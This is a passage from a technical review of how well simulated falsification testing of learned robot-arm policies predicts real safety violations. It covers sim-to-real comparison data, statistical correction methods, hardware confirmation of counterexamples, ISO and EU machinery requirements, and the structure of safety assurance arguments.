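Each policy did each task 30 times in the normal scene and 30 times in changed scenes, 15 with a recoloured target and 15 with the objects moved. This gives twelve settings with 30 simulated and 30 real runs each. Each table cell gives the number of runs out of 30 for π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.6, in that order. A safe completion is a run in which the robot finished the task without a violation.

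| Scene | Safe completions, simulated | Safe completions, real | Violations, simulated | Violations, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered table, normal | 24, 23, 10 | 26, 20, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 4 |
| Cluttered table, changed | 18, 15, 8 | 13, 8, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 17, 20, 16 |
| Drawer, normal | 12, 8, 1 | 16, 8, 1 | 6, 9, 12 | 4, 4, 21 |
| Drawer, changed | 7, 1, 0 | 5, 2, 1 | 4, 6, 9 | 19, 14, 4 |

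Across the twelve settings, the correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for safe completions, but only 0.09 for violations.

Peng and colleagues' data support the claim that simulation predicts which policy more often finishes the task safely, which is narrower than their claim that it predicts which policy is safer. The simulator ranked the policies correctly by safe completion in all four scenes. For violations alone, it was right in only two of six comparisons between policies. All six come from the drawer task, because there were no violations at the simulated cluttered table. In the changed drawer scene, the real order by violations was the exact reverse of the simulated one.

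The simulator also mispredicted the effect of changing the drawer scene. Simulated violations fell slightly for all three policies, but on the real arm they rose from 4 to 19 for π0.5 and from 4 to 14 for π0.

Simulated and real results differ most on the cluttered table, with no violations in 180 simulated runs and 57 in 180 real ones. More simulated runs would probably not have revealed any violations, since the full benchmark's 5,775 simulated runs on cluttered tables also produced none.

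The study does not establish why the gap is so large. The real scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, and an operator scored the real runs while a program scored the simulated ones. Part of the gap may therefore come from scoring, for example if the operator counted a leaning cup as knocked over and the program did not. Peng and colleagues could test this by having the operator score videos of the simulated runs.

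Half of the simulated violation rates are zero, so they can't vary with the real rates. This floor effect lowers the correlation but does not explain all of the mismatch, because the six drawer settings alone give a correlation of only 0.02. With only twelve points, the 95 percent confidence interval around the correlation of 0.09 runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a larger study could still find a moderate correlation.

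The agreement on safe completions is also weaker evidence than it looks. The policies ranked the same in all four scenes, with π0.5 first, π0 second and GR00T last, so the study tested agreement on only one ranking. In the changed drawer scene, two more safe completions by GR00T on the real arm would have changed the order. The 30 runs in each normal scene repeat a single arrangement of objects, so they show how much a policy varies in that arrangement but little about how it would do in others.

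In the changed cluttered scene, π0.5 completed the task 27 times on the real arm and 18 times in simulation, but 14 of the 27 real completions included a violation. Success counts alone would miss those violations and would suggest that the simulation underestimates π0.5's performance.

Some kinds of failure did carry over from simulation to the real arm. In both, GR00T opened the drawer only after knocking over an object. Engineers can use the simulator to learn that this failure needs fixing, but not to predict how often it will happen.

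### Agreement on individual failures

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) compared individual failures in simulation and on a real robot, a small rover that drives laps using a neural network. A search had generated 600 alterations to the rover's camera images. The researchers picked 60 of them, half of which had made the simulated rover leave its course. They tested each of the 60 twice in simulation and once on the real rover.

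| | Real rover left the course | Real rover finished the lap |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the course | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover finished the lap | 28 | 31 |

The simulator was right 95 percent of the time when it predicted a failure and wrong 47 percent of the time when it predicted a safe lap. It therefore produced few spurious counterexamples but missed many real failures.

The table counts each real run twice, once for each simulation, so it contains 60 real outcomes, not 120. Battery problems probably did not cause the missed failures, because the rover had to complete two laps with unaltered images after each recharge before the tests continued. All the alterations came from a search for images that mislead the network, so ordinary scenes should produce far fewer missed failures.

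The study reports that the simulator caught 67 percent of the real failures, but this figure depends on the researchers' choice to make half the sample simulated failures. If only a tenth of the sample had failed in simulation, and the rates of real failure among simulated failures and simulated passes had stayed the same, the figure would have been 18 percent.

A test with a self-driving car gave a different balance of errors. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crossed the road and hesitated. They generated 1,294 cases by varying when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. In about 2 percent of the cases, the car and pedestrian came closer together than the set limit.

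They then ran seven of the cases on a test track with a pedestrian dummy. In 8 runs of the cases that had failed in simulation, the car broke the limit 5 times and hit the dummy in one of those runs. It also broke the limit in 1 of 15 runs of the cases that had been safe in simulation. They had chosen that case as marginally safe, but the closest distance fell from 5.85 metres in simulation to 1.94 metres on the track.

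A simulator can miss a failure if the simulated person behaves too uniformly. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human--Robot Teams* (2016) compared 500 simulated handovers with 100 real trials in which a robot handed an object to a person. In some of the real trials, the robot's sensors failed to register that the person was pulling on the object, and recordings showed that these people had pulled more gently than others. Simulating a person who always pulls firmly would never reveal this fault. In simulation, the researchers found a different fault, in which the control program crashed when the motion planner took too long. They could not tell whether this would ever happen on the real robot, and more real trials could not have ruled it out completely.

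Real runs can also help engineers find failures that the simulator misses. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) combined a simulation-based testing method with a small amount of data from the real system. In its two examples, the combined method discovered failures with 89 and 100 percent accuracy, compared with 11 and 36 percent for a predictor that used only simulation.

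### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining many cheap predictions with a few accurate measurements. Badithela and colleagues apply it to robots under the name SureSim, with simulated runs as the predictions and real runs as the measurements. They draw scenes at random from a test distribution, simulate all of them, and run a random few on the real robot as well. One version of the estimate is

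estimated rate = (1/N) × the sum of f over the N extra simulated runs + (1/n) × the sum of (Y − f) over the n pairs

Here f is the simulated outcome and Y is the real one, each coded as 1 for a violation and 0 for a safe run. The first term is the violation rate in simulation. The second, called the rectifier, is the simulator's average error.

Suppose 2 percent of 5,000 simulated reaches at the table end in a violation. The engineers then run 50 further scenes both in simulation and on the real robot, and see one simulated violation (2 percent) and three real ones (6 percent). The estimated real violation rate is 2 + (6 − 2) = 6 percent.

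Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs. The 5,000 simulated runs contribute a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. The rectifier's standard error depends on whether the two kinds of violation occurred in the same scenes:

| Evidence | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 50 real runs alone | 3.4 points |
| 50 pairs, simulated violation in the same scene as a real one | 2.8 points |
| 50 pairs, simulated violation in a different scene | 4.0 points |

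In the last case, the engineers would have done better to ignore the simulator. Even in the better case, the standard error would stay at 2.8 percentage points after millions more simulated runs, and halving it would take about 200 pairs. These standard errors are only rough because there were so few violations. An exact calculation from the 50 real runs alone gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 17 percent. Badithela and colleagues use a method that gives valid intervals for any number of runs.

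Tests of SureSim measured task performance, scored from 0 to 1, using about 120 real objects and 3D models made from a photograph of each. To make the paired outcomes agree better, the policy used the same random seed in simulation and on the real robot, and each simulated score was averaged over slightly different starting positions. With 60 pairs, SureSim matched the precision of a larger set of real runs. It needed over 25 percent fewer real trials for a policy trained to pick up a tomato, and over 20 percent fewer for a fine-tuned π0.

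Adding simulated tests did not reduce the number of real tests needed when π0 was tested only from three easy starting positions. The real scores from those positions averaged 0.98, and their correlation with the simulated scores was −0.05. The differences between real and simulated scores varied about twice as much as the real scores, so correcting the simulator added more uncertainty than it removed.

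A robot fit to work near people should resemble this last case, because violations should be rare and almost every run should have the same outcome. The low correlation for violations in ManiGuard is another reason to doubt that the method would save many real safety tests, although that correlation compares rates between settings, not individual pairs. The reported saving of 20 to 25 percent therefore may not apply to safety violations.

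### Why an average cannot clear a counterexample

SureSim estimates the average over a test distribution, while falsification searches for individual scenes where the robot does badly. Suppose a left hand in a grey sleeve reaches in from behind the tray once in 10,000 reaches, and the gripper hits it every time. These collisions add only 0.01 percentage points to the average violation rate. Fifty randomly drawn pairs have a 0.5 percent chance of including such a reach, so the engineers could estimate the average accurately without discovering this hazard.

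SureSim, like the zero-failure bound, requires independent draws, so scenes chosen by a search can't serve as the pairs. Engineers should use the random pairs to estimate the average and test each counterexample separately, with several real runs of that scene.

### Confirming a counterexample on hardware

To confirm simulated results on a track, Fremont and colleagues used a motor and pulley to pull a platform carrying a soft pedestrian dummy, designed to look like a person to the car's sensors. They wanted the dummy to start when the car came within a set distance, but the platform did not support this, so they rewrote the scenario to use a time delay. Someone started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. They also left out one group of simulated failures because the equipment made them hard to reproduce. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scene and another half a day for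 about 25 runs.

Each case had to be repeated because results varied between runs. One case that had failed in simulation was run four times on the track, where the closest distances were 2.06, 2.24, 4.02 and 6.19 metres. The minimum allowed was 2.5 metres, so two of the four runs passed, and someone who ran the case only once could easily have called the counterexample spurious.

For some track runs, Fremont and colleagues measured how the dummy moved and simulated those movements five times. The car's simulated paths were much closer to one another than to its real path, so random variation in the car's software could not explain most of the difference. Resimulating the measured movements also helps engineers distinguish a simulator error from a dummy that started too late.

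Engineers could adapt this approach for the arm at the table as follows, though nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. Repeat the counterexample in simulation with fresh random seeds and different contact settings, and choose a nearby safe scene as a control.
2. Rebuild both scenes on the real table. Put a soft dummy hand with the right glove and sleeve on a motor-driven slide, and keep everyone outside the fence.
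3. Run the arm slowly first, with the dummy slowed by the same factor, to see whether the gripper heads for the hand.
4. Run both scenes several times at full speed, and record the movements of the arm and the dummy.
5. Replace the dummy with a force and pressure measuring device and replay the recorded approach.

The engineers need the separate replay because a policy that uses cameras might react differently to a measuring device than to a hand. They should run the first tests with the safety functions on. If they later switch these off to test the policy alone, they need another way to limit damage, such as a dummy that breaks away on contact.

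A slow run can confirm that the gripper heads for the hand, but it can't show that the arm would stop in time at full speed. With the reaction time and braking used earlier, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 0.25 metres before it stops. At half that speed it travels 0.09 metres, because the braking distance falls to a quarter. Slow motion can also make the policy appear more responsive. If it commits to 0.4 seconds of movement before using new images, a hand at half speed moves only half as far in that time. A violation that disappears at low speed may therefore still occur at full speed.

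### Accidents and near-misses

None of these studies compares falsification results with records of accidents or near-misses involving robots near people. They show how well simulation matches tests that researchers arranged, and the failures in those tests may differ from those in ordinary work.

The closest evidence is the opinion of practitioners. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) reports how eight participants responded to results from Surrealist, a tool that generates simulated obstacle courses. The robot succeeded in 40.3 percent of one suite of 429 test cases. Half of the participants had no concern about the sim-to-real gap, and the other half had only marginal concern. One said that every failure they had seen had already appeared with Surrealist. This suggests that the tool misses few failures, but it relies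 on one person's memory, and people may better remember the failures they recognise.

A factory could collect stronger evidence by saving the list of hazards from a search before the robot starts work, then checking each later near-miss against it. If 24 of the first 30 near-misses matched hazards on the list, the search would have identified the hazards behind 80 percent of them, with a 95 percent range of about 61 to 92 percent. The engineers would have to finalize the list beforehand, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a vague entry covered an event. They would also have to separately count near-misses from hazards they had already repaired, since a successful repair prevents the near-misses that would have confirmed the search.

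## What a certification argument can take from falsification

If engineers finalise a hazard list before the robot starts work, they can also include it in the cell's safety documents. An assessor will want to know which of the required claims the simulated runs support.

### What the standards require

Hartmann and colleagues compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the integrators who build a robot into a workplace. The 2025 edition drops the term "collaborative robot" because safety beside people depends on the whole application, including the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machines. A certificate for the arm is therefore not enough to establish that a person can work safely beside it. A learned policy would most naturally count as part of the task program. Hartmann and colleagues mention no requirement specific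 to learned policies, but they discuss only some of the changes.

Both parts leave the method of risk assessment to ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety. Engineers define how people will use the machine, identify the hazards, estimate and evaluate each risk, reduce the risks that are too high, and repeat. They must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the designer did not intend but that follows from predictable human behaviour. Huck and colleagues point out that an analysis of only the expected workflow does not meet this requirement. Part 2 now lists 22 kinds of task to consider, up from 10, including commissioning, software integration and disposal. At the table, these tasks include realigning a camera as well as straightening parts.

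Safety functions have to reach a performance level under ISO 13849, which has five levels from a to e. Level d corresponds to a dangerous failure rate between one in 10 million and one in a million per hour, and the standard also sets requirements for the control system's design. According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218-1:2025 requires level d for most robots and level b for those with a moving mass of up to 10 kilograms, a force of up to 50 newtons and a speed of up to 0.25 m/s. The arm at the table moves at 1 m/s, so it needs level d.

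Integrators must verify and validate the finished cell. Part 2 has a table that matches each requirement to suitable methods, but the table is now only guidance, so engineers have some freedom to choose a method. They must still measure contact forces and pressures.

| Subject | What engineers must do | What simulation can add |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | identify them for all tasks and foreseeable misuse | further hazards, since ISO 12100 does not prescribe one search method |
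| Separation distance | calculate it with the formula in a binding annex | a check that the calculated distance works in this layout |
| Contact force and pressure | measure them | a choice of which contacts to measure |
| Performance level | show that the safety function's design reaches it | tests of the function's settings, but no evidence of the level itself |
| Learned policy | include its hazards in the risk assessment | counterexamples, with no stated rule for how much a clean search counts |

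Hartmann and colleagues suggest that validated simulation could in theory eventually replace extensive force measurements, but this is a research goal, and the standard does not permit it today.

These standards do not cover every robot near people. Part 1 excludes service robots that interact with the public, and Part 2 excludes the integration of robots into mobile platforms. Engineers testing a robot that drives among pedestrians therefore have to look to other standards for its limits.

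### European law from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets health and safety requirements for machinery. It will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an overview by the law firm Gowling WLG. A table in ISO 10218-1:2025 links the standard's clauses to the directive. Engineers whose cell enters service in February 2027 will have to check the cell against the new regulation instead.

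The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. The scanner's protective stop fits this definition, but a policy that places parts in a row does not. The difference matters because an independent body must assess some machine-learning products. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that require this assessment. One is safety components that use machine learning to perform safety functions and whose behaviour is fully or partially "self-evolving". Another is machinery with such systems built in, as Gowling WLG explains.

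If the integrator replaces the laser scanner with a neural network that recognises hands in the camera images and triggers the stop, that network performs a safety function. It is less clear whether the network is "self-evolving" if its weights are fixed after training. Gowling WLG's summary includes any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions, which is broader than the category's wording. An integrator should settle this with an assessment body before choosing this design. Using a conventional scanner avoids the question, even if a learned policy moves the arm.

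The policy still belongs in the risk assessment. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary for makers of agricultural machinery, notes that the assessment must take self-evolving behaviour into account. Gowling WLG adds that self-evolving machinery must stay within defined limits however its behaviour changes.

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added further duties, but it was amended by a law of 8 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the amendment exempts machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI, so a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate assessment under the Act.

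Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products as a safety component. The AI Act's high-risk duties will no longer apply to the robot cell on either date. Mondaq describes this change as removing duplicate requirements while keeping an equivalent level of protection. Social Europe's opinion piece *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the equivalent rules do not exist yet, because the European Commission has until August 2028 to add them to the machinery regulation. The objection is correct about AI-specific duties, such as those on training data, but the machinery regulation's own requirements will apply to the cell and its safety functions from January 2027.

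### How driving regulators admit simulation

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows manufacturers to use simulation as part of their evidence if they first show that the simulator is credible for the purpose. The regulation and related guidance from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) divide credibility into five properties, which the following table applies to the robot arm.

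| Property | What the manufacturer has to show | Example for the table |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | what the simulator can represent, and the risks of relying on it | it includes sleeves and reaches, but no glove that can catch on the gripper |
| Accuracy | how closely its results match measurements | simulated and measured stopping distances |
| Correctness | that its data and calculations are sound | no false overlaps between a hand and the gripper |
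| Usability | what training and experience its users need | who sets up the simulated worker and judges the counterexamples |
| Fitness for purpose | that it suits the claim and the conditions of use | suitable for separation, but not for contact force |

The evidence includes records of software versions and input data, tests of how much the results depend on uncertain inputs, and comparisons with physical tests. UNECE's guidance also combines simulation with track tests, tests in real traffic, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in use, so approval never depends on simulation alone.

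Much of this approach would suit robot cells, and the standards already require some of the data. For robots without a function that limits their stopping time or distance, ISO 10218-1:2025 requires stopping measurements at 33, 66 and 100 percent of maximum speed, load and extension. Part 2 requires integrators to document the response times of safety functions and, for power and force limiting, the effective masses and contact areas. Engineers can compare these values with the simulator's settings before they run any searches.

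The cost of validating a simulator would be harder to justify for a robot cell than for a vehicle. A vehicle approval covers every vehicle of that type, so the manufacturer can spread the cost over thousands of sales, while an integrator may build only one cell. Robot manufacturers could help by validating a simulated arm once for all customers. The integrator would then validate only the layout, the cameras and the simulated worker, although the least data is available for the simulated worker.

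Driving also has an authority that can reject weak evidence, whereas manufacturers of most machinery assess conformity themselves. Nobody outside the company may ever read a credibility report for a robot cell. Anyone who wants to rely on simulation for more than finding faults should therefore have an independent assessor review its credibility.

### An argument with five premises

In an assurance argument, engineers state a claim about safety in a particular use and support each step with evidence. AMLAS, guidance that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, describes how to do this for machine-learning components. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. AMLAS derives the learned component's safety requirements from the hazards of the whole system, so a high task success rate is useful evidence only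 if some hazard depends on task success.

Falsification belongs mainly to the verification stage. AMLAS keeps verification data separate from the data used in development, and the same rule should apply to counterexamples. If engineers retrain the policy on 40 counterexamples, they can replay those scenes to check whether the repair worked there, but they need a new search to find out whether the policy improved elsewhere.

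For the table, the claim might be that the arm, with its policy and safety functions, stays within its separation and force limits during intended use and foreseeable misuse. A campaign without violations supports this claim if five premises hold:

1. The formulas match the limits.
2. The tested version is the one that runs at the table.
3. The simulated people and scenes include the foreseeable ones.
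4. The simulator's error is bounded for the quantity in each formula.
5. The search would probably have found a fault if there were one.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If engineers were 90 percent confident in each and the premises were independent, they could be 59 percent confident that all five are true (0.9⁵). Without independence, the figure could be as low as 50 percent. These numbers are rough, but they show why a large campaign that finds no failures can still be weak evidence.

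A counterexample needs much less support. Engineers only have to check the formula, the version and the simulator for that run, and they can often do so by repeating the run on the real arm.

### Matching the formulas to the limits

Engineers can test a formula on short runs whose correct verdict they know, such as a normal protective stop, a late stop and a hand resting on a parked arm. Someone who didn't write the formula should work out the verdicts from the standard. This catches mistakes such as a separation formula that counts successful stops as violations.

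ISO/TS 15066 is ambiguous about how to assess a hand that the arm clamps only briefly. Kirschner and colleagues describe five ways to do it under the specification. Three allow engineers to calculate the force. The other two treat the contact as quasi-static (lasting), for which the specification has no force model, so engineers can only measure the force. One assessor could therefore accept a simulated force as evidence while another considers it irrelevant.

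The engineers can agree with the assessor on how to interpret the limit before the search starts, and state that interpretation beside the result. If they can't agree, they should use the stricter limit and support the force claim only with measurements. The separation claim can still rest partly on simulation.

The force limits in the specification also apply only to blunt surfaces and to arm poses that are not near a singularity, as Kirschner and colleagues note. Near a singularity, such as when it is almost straight, the arm can no longer move freely in every direction. According to the specification, engineers should avoid sharp contacts and contacts in these poses altogether. In a conventional program, engineers choose the poses in advance, but a learned policy may straighten the arm to reach a distant part or pick up a part with its sharp edge pointing outwards. The test therefore needs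 formulas that forbid these contacts at any force.

### Testing the version that runs at the table

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standards require checksums for the settings of safety functions. Engineers can also use checksums for the policy's weights, the image-processing software, the instruction text and the code that turns the network's output into motor commands.

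The robot may behave differently from the simulation even if their files match. If the computer at the table takes 0.2 seconds longer than the simulated one to process an image, a hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels another 0.32 metres before the policy responds to it. A new camera lens or a different graphics processor can also change the policy's actions. The engineers should measure the delay at the table and compare the policy's actions there with its simulated actions for the same recorded images.

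Frequent retraining is a more serious problem because each new version makes the earlier results less relevant, yet the law doesn't necessarily require a new assessment. Under the European Union's machinery regulation, a digital change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that alter the existing safety control system or additional measures for stability or strength. Planned retraining would usually fall outside this definition, even if it changed the policy's behaviour in every scene.

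Engineers should set their own rule for retesting after each change. For example, they could replay all stored counterexamples, repeat a fixed number of random runs and start a new search. If the policy continues to learn while in use, the version in use is no longer the one that was tested, and the safety claim has to rest on functions that limit the arm whatever the policy commands.

### Including the foreseeable people and scenes

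The risk assessment should determine what the simulation includes. For each task and foreseeable error, engineers can record which scenario parameters represent it, and list the tasks and errors that the simulator can't represent. At the table, they might find that the search covers early reaches and dropped parts but leaves out a technician with both hands on the camera mount. They then have to address the risk to the technician in another way, for example by requiring the arm to be powered off during this work.

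This approach is partly circular because engineers use a search to find hazards they might have overlooked, but they also choose the behaviours that the search can try. If nobody thinks of a second worker leaning in, that worker will be missing from both the risk assessment and the simulation.

The circularity is only partial, because a search can combine familiar actions in unfamiliar ways. For example, the virtual worker who started a robot with an elbow was only reaching for a workpiece. Recordings of real work and near-misses can also add behaviours that nobody listed. Engineers don't have to include every conceivable misuse, only what they can reasonably foresee. They should include a worker who holds a part in front of the scanner to keep the arm running. Hartmann and colleagues mention new guidance on preventing people from bypassing safeguards at stations where they load parts by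 hand.

The machinery regulation widens the range further because, according to Gowling WLG, foreseeable misuse will explicitly include malicious acts by third parties. For a vision-language-action model connected to the factory network, these could include an intruder changing the written instruction or the camera images. A search over ordinary instructions would not cover such an attack. The simplest defence is to prevent both inputs from affecting the scanner or the protective stop, and to test the cell with arbitrary commands from the policy.

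### Bounding the simulator's error

Engineers need a separate error bound for each quantity they use. In the paired tests on ManiGuard's policies, simulation predicted safe completions fairly well but violations hardly at all. Similarly, a simulator that gives accurate distances may give force estimates that are too inaccurate to use.

Engineers can turn the simulator's error in distance into a safety margin. Suppose they run 59 randomly chosen reaches both in simulation and at the real table with a dummy hand, and the simulator overstates the closest distance by at most 0.06 metres. They can then be 95 percent confident that the error exceeds 0.06 metres in no more than 5 percent of such reaches, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. In the search, they replace the formula "no contact while the arm is moving" with "never closer than 0.06 metres while the arm is moving".

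This margin doesn't cover the remaining 5 percent of scenes, which may include the ones that matter. A violation could occur in one reach out of 10,000, and the simulator could be wrong about that reach. It helps to draw the pairs from reaches in which the simulated hand and gripper come close, since a large error matters little when they are a metre apart, but this still doesn't produce a bound for every scene.

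The margin is much more reliable for the arm's braking than for the policy's path. Braking distance changes fairly smoothly with speed, load and pose, so measurements at the extremes are a good guide to the values between them. The policy's path can change abruptly, and measuring average error can't rule that out.

### The chance that the search would have found a fault

Planted faults and a fixed number of random runs provide the evidence for the last premise. The engineers should report the smallest planted faults the search reliably found and any it missed.

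An assessor could object that engineers plant only faults they can imagine. A second team with its own simulated worker and search method can reduce this problem, especially if it has no access to the first team's results. The two teams may still make the same mistakes if they share a simulator.

No further testing removes the objection completely, so the engineers have to narrow the claim. An assessor can check the claim that the search found no violations and reliably finds faults that fill 1 percent of the scenario space, but not the claim that the policy has no dangerous behaviour.

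### Finding hazards for the risk assessment

Falsification is most useful for finding hazards, and a robot cell can benefit from it immediately. Huck and colleagues point out that companies often already have a simulation model from development. The search also needs no explicit description of how the safety measures work. They present their method as a way to supplement existing hazard analysis, not replace it, and Huck repeats this in his thesis.

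Suppose the search at the table finds that the gripper comes down on the worker's forearm when a grey sleeve is over the tray. Engineers confirm the failure by repeating the run with a dummy arm, then enter the hazard in the risk assessment. They estimate how severe the contact would be, how often workers wear grey sleeves and whether someone could pull back in time.

ISO 12100 then sets an order for reducing the risk. Engineers first try to change the design, for example by moving the tray so that the gripper never passes above a forearm. If this isn't enough, they add protective measures, such as a lower speed limit whenever a hand is near the tray. Warnings and instructions, such as a sign telling workers not to wear grey sleeves, come last.

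Retraining the policy would be worthwhile, but engineers should not treat it as a protective measure, because the retrained policy has no performance level and might not also handle a dark blue sleeve. The speed limit protects the worker in either sleeve.

The search should be able to add entries to the hazard list but never remove them. If an experienced engineer thinks the gripper might trap a finger against the tray and 3,000 simulated runs show no such case, the hazard stays on the list until someone measures it or changes the design. With this rule, a poor simulator wastes the engineers' time but doesn't make the worker less safe than an assessment without simulation would. The main danger is that a team with a search program might do the ordinary analysis less carefully.

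### Checking how the safety functions are configured

A credible simulation can do more for claims about the settings of the scanner and the protective stop, because both follow fixed rules and react to a few measurable quantities. The driving regulators' approach is a good model here, because engineers can validate the simulator for the exact distances and times the claim depends on.

With the values used earlier, the arm at the table needs a separation distance of 1.09 metres. Suppose an integrator forgets to include the control system's reaction time of 0.1 seconds. The calculation then adds only 0.48 metres for the worker's walking, 0.15 metres for the arm's braking and 0.20 metres for allowances, so the integrator sets the scanner to 0.83 metres.

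A search that varies the worker's approach soon finds a case where the worker walks straight at the arm while it moves towards them. The gap closes by 0.89 metres between detection and standstill, but only 0.83 metres is available, so even with perfect sensing the arm is still moving at about 0.12 m/s when it touches the worker. If the worker is 0.20 metres closer than the scanner indicates, which is the full allowance, the contact speed rises to about 0.47 m/s.

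An engineer could find this mistake by checking the sum. A search is more useful for layouts that a simple sum can't check. If the scanner and stop also prevent contact when the search commands arbitrary arm motions, retraining the policy doesn't invalidate that result, as long as the hardware, limits and layout stay the same.

When a hand enters the tray, the arm would have to slow down and switch to power and force limiting instead of stopping. Engineers can use simulation to check whether the arm always slows down before a hand arrives and which parts of the body it could trap. They then measure the force of the worst contacts.

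These results would support a claim such as "for all tested approaches, the arm slows to its permitted speed before it can touch the worker". Engineers should confirm the claim with a few real tests, including the approaches with the smallest simulated margins. The results would not support a claim about the performance level, because a simulated stop works every time unless the engineers program it to fail. Even a million successful simulated stops are no evidence of how often a real relay sticks. Engineers can simulate a failed scanner to find out what would happen to the worker, but the probability of that failure has to come from the analysis of the hardware and control software.

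### Supporting a violation rate for the policy

Simulation provides the weakest support for numerical claims about the policy itself, for example that it causes forbidden contact in less than 0.1 percent of reaches. To support such a claim, engineers need both realistic probabilities for everything workers do and a simulator that reproduces violations.

Suppose 3,000 random simulated reaches produce no violations, which gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the violation rate per reach. If the simulator shows only half of the violations that would occur at the real table, the real bound doubles to 0.2 percent. At 120 reaches an hour, that bound allows about one violation every four hours.

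The engineers would also have to know that the simulator shows half of the violations rather than a tenth. To estimate this share to within about ten percentage points, they would need roughly 96 real violations. At a real rate of 0.1 percent, collecting those would take 96,000 reaches with a dummy hand, or 800 hours of continuous testing. By then, the real tests would give a good estimate of the violation rate without the simulator.

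A supporter of the driving regulators' approach could reply that simulation, track tests and monitoring in traffic can support one another, so no single source has to justify the whole claim. The same approach could work for robots once factories have recorded enough reaches and near-misses. This is a reasonable plan for a manufacturer with hundreds of identical cells, but the integrator of a single new cell has to decide whether a worker may stand at the table before that cell has any operating data.

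Engineers can still use a rate from simulation where an error in it would not put the worker at risk. They can compare two versions of the policy on the same random scenes, or estimate how often the protective stop will interrupt the work. If the new version commands a dangerous motion in 60 of 3,000 simulated reaches and the old one does so in 12, they have a good reason to keep the old version. They should not use either figure to choose a slower protective stop, a smaller scanner field or a lower performance level.
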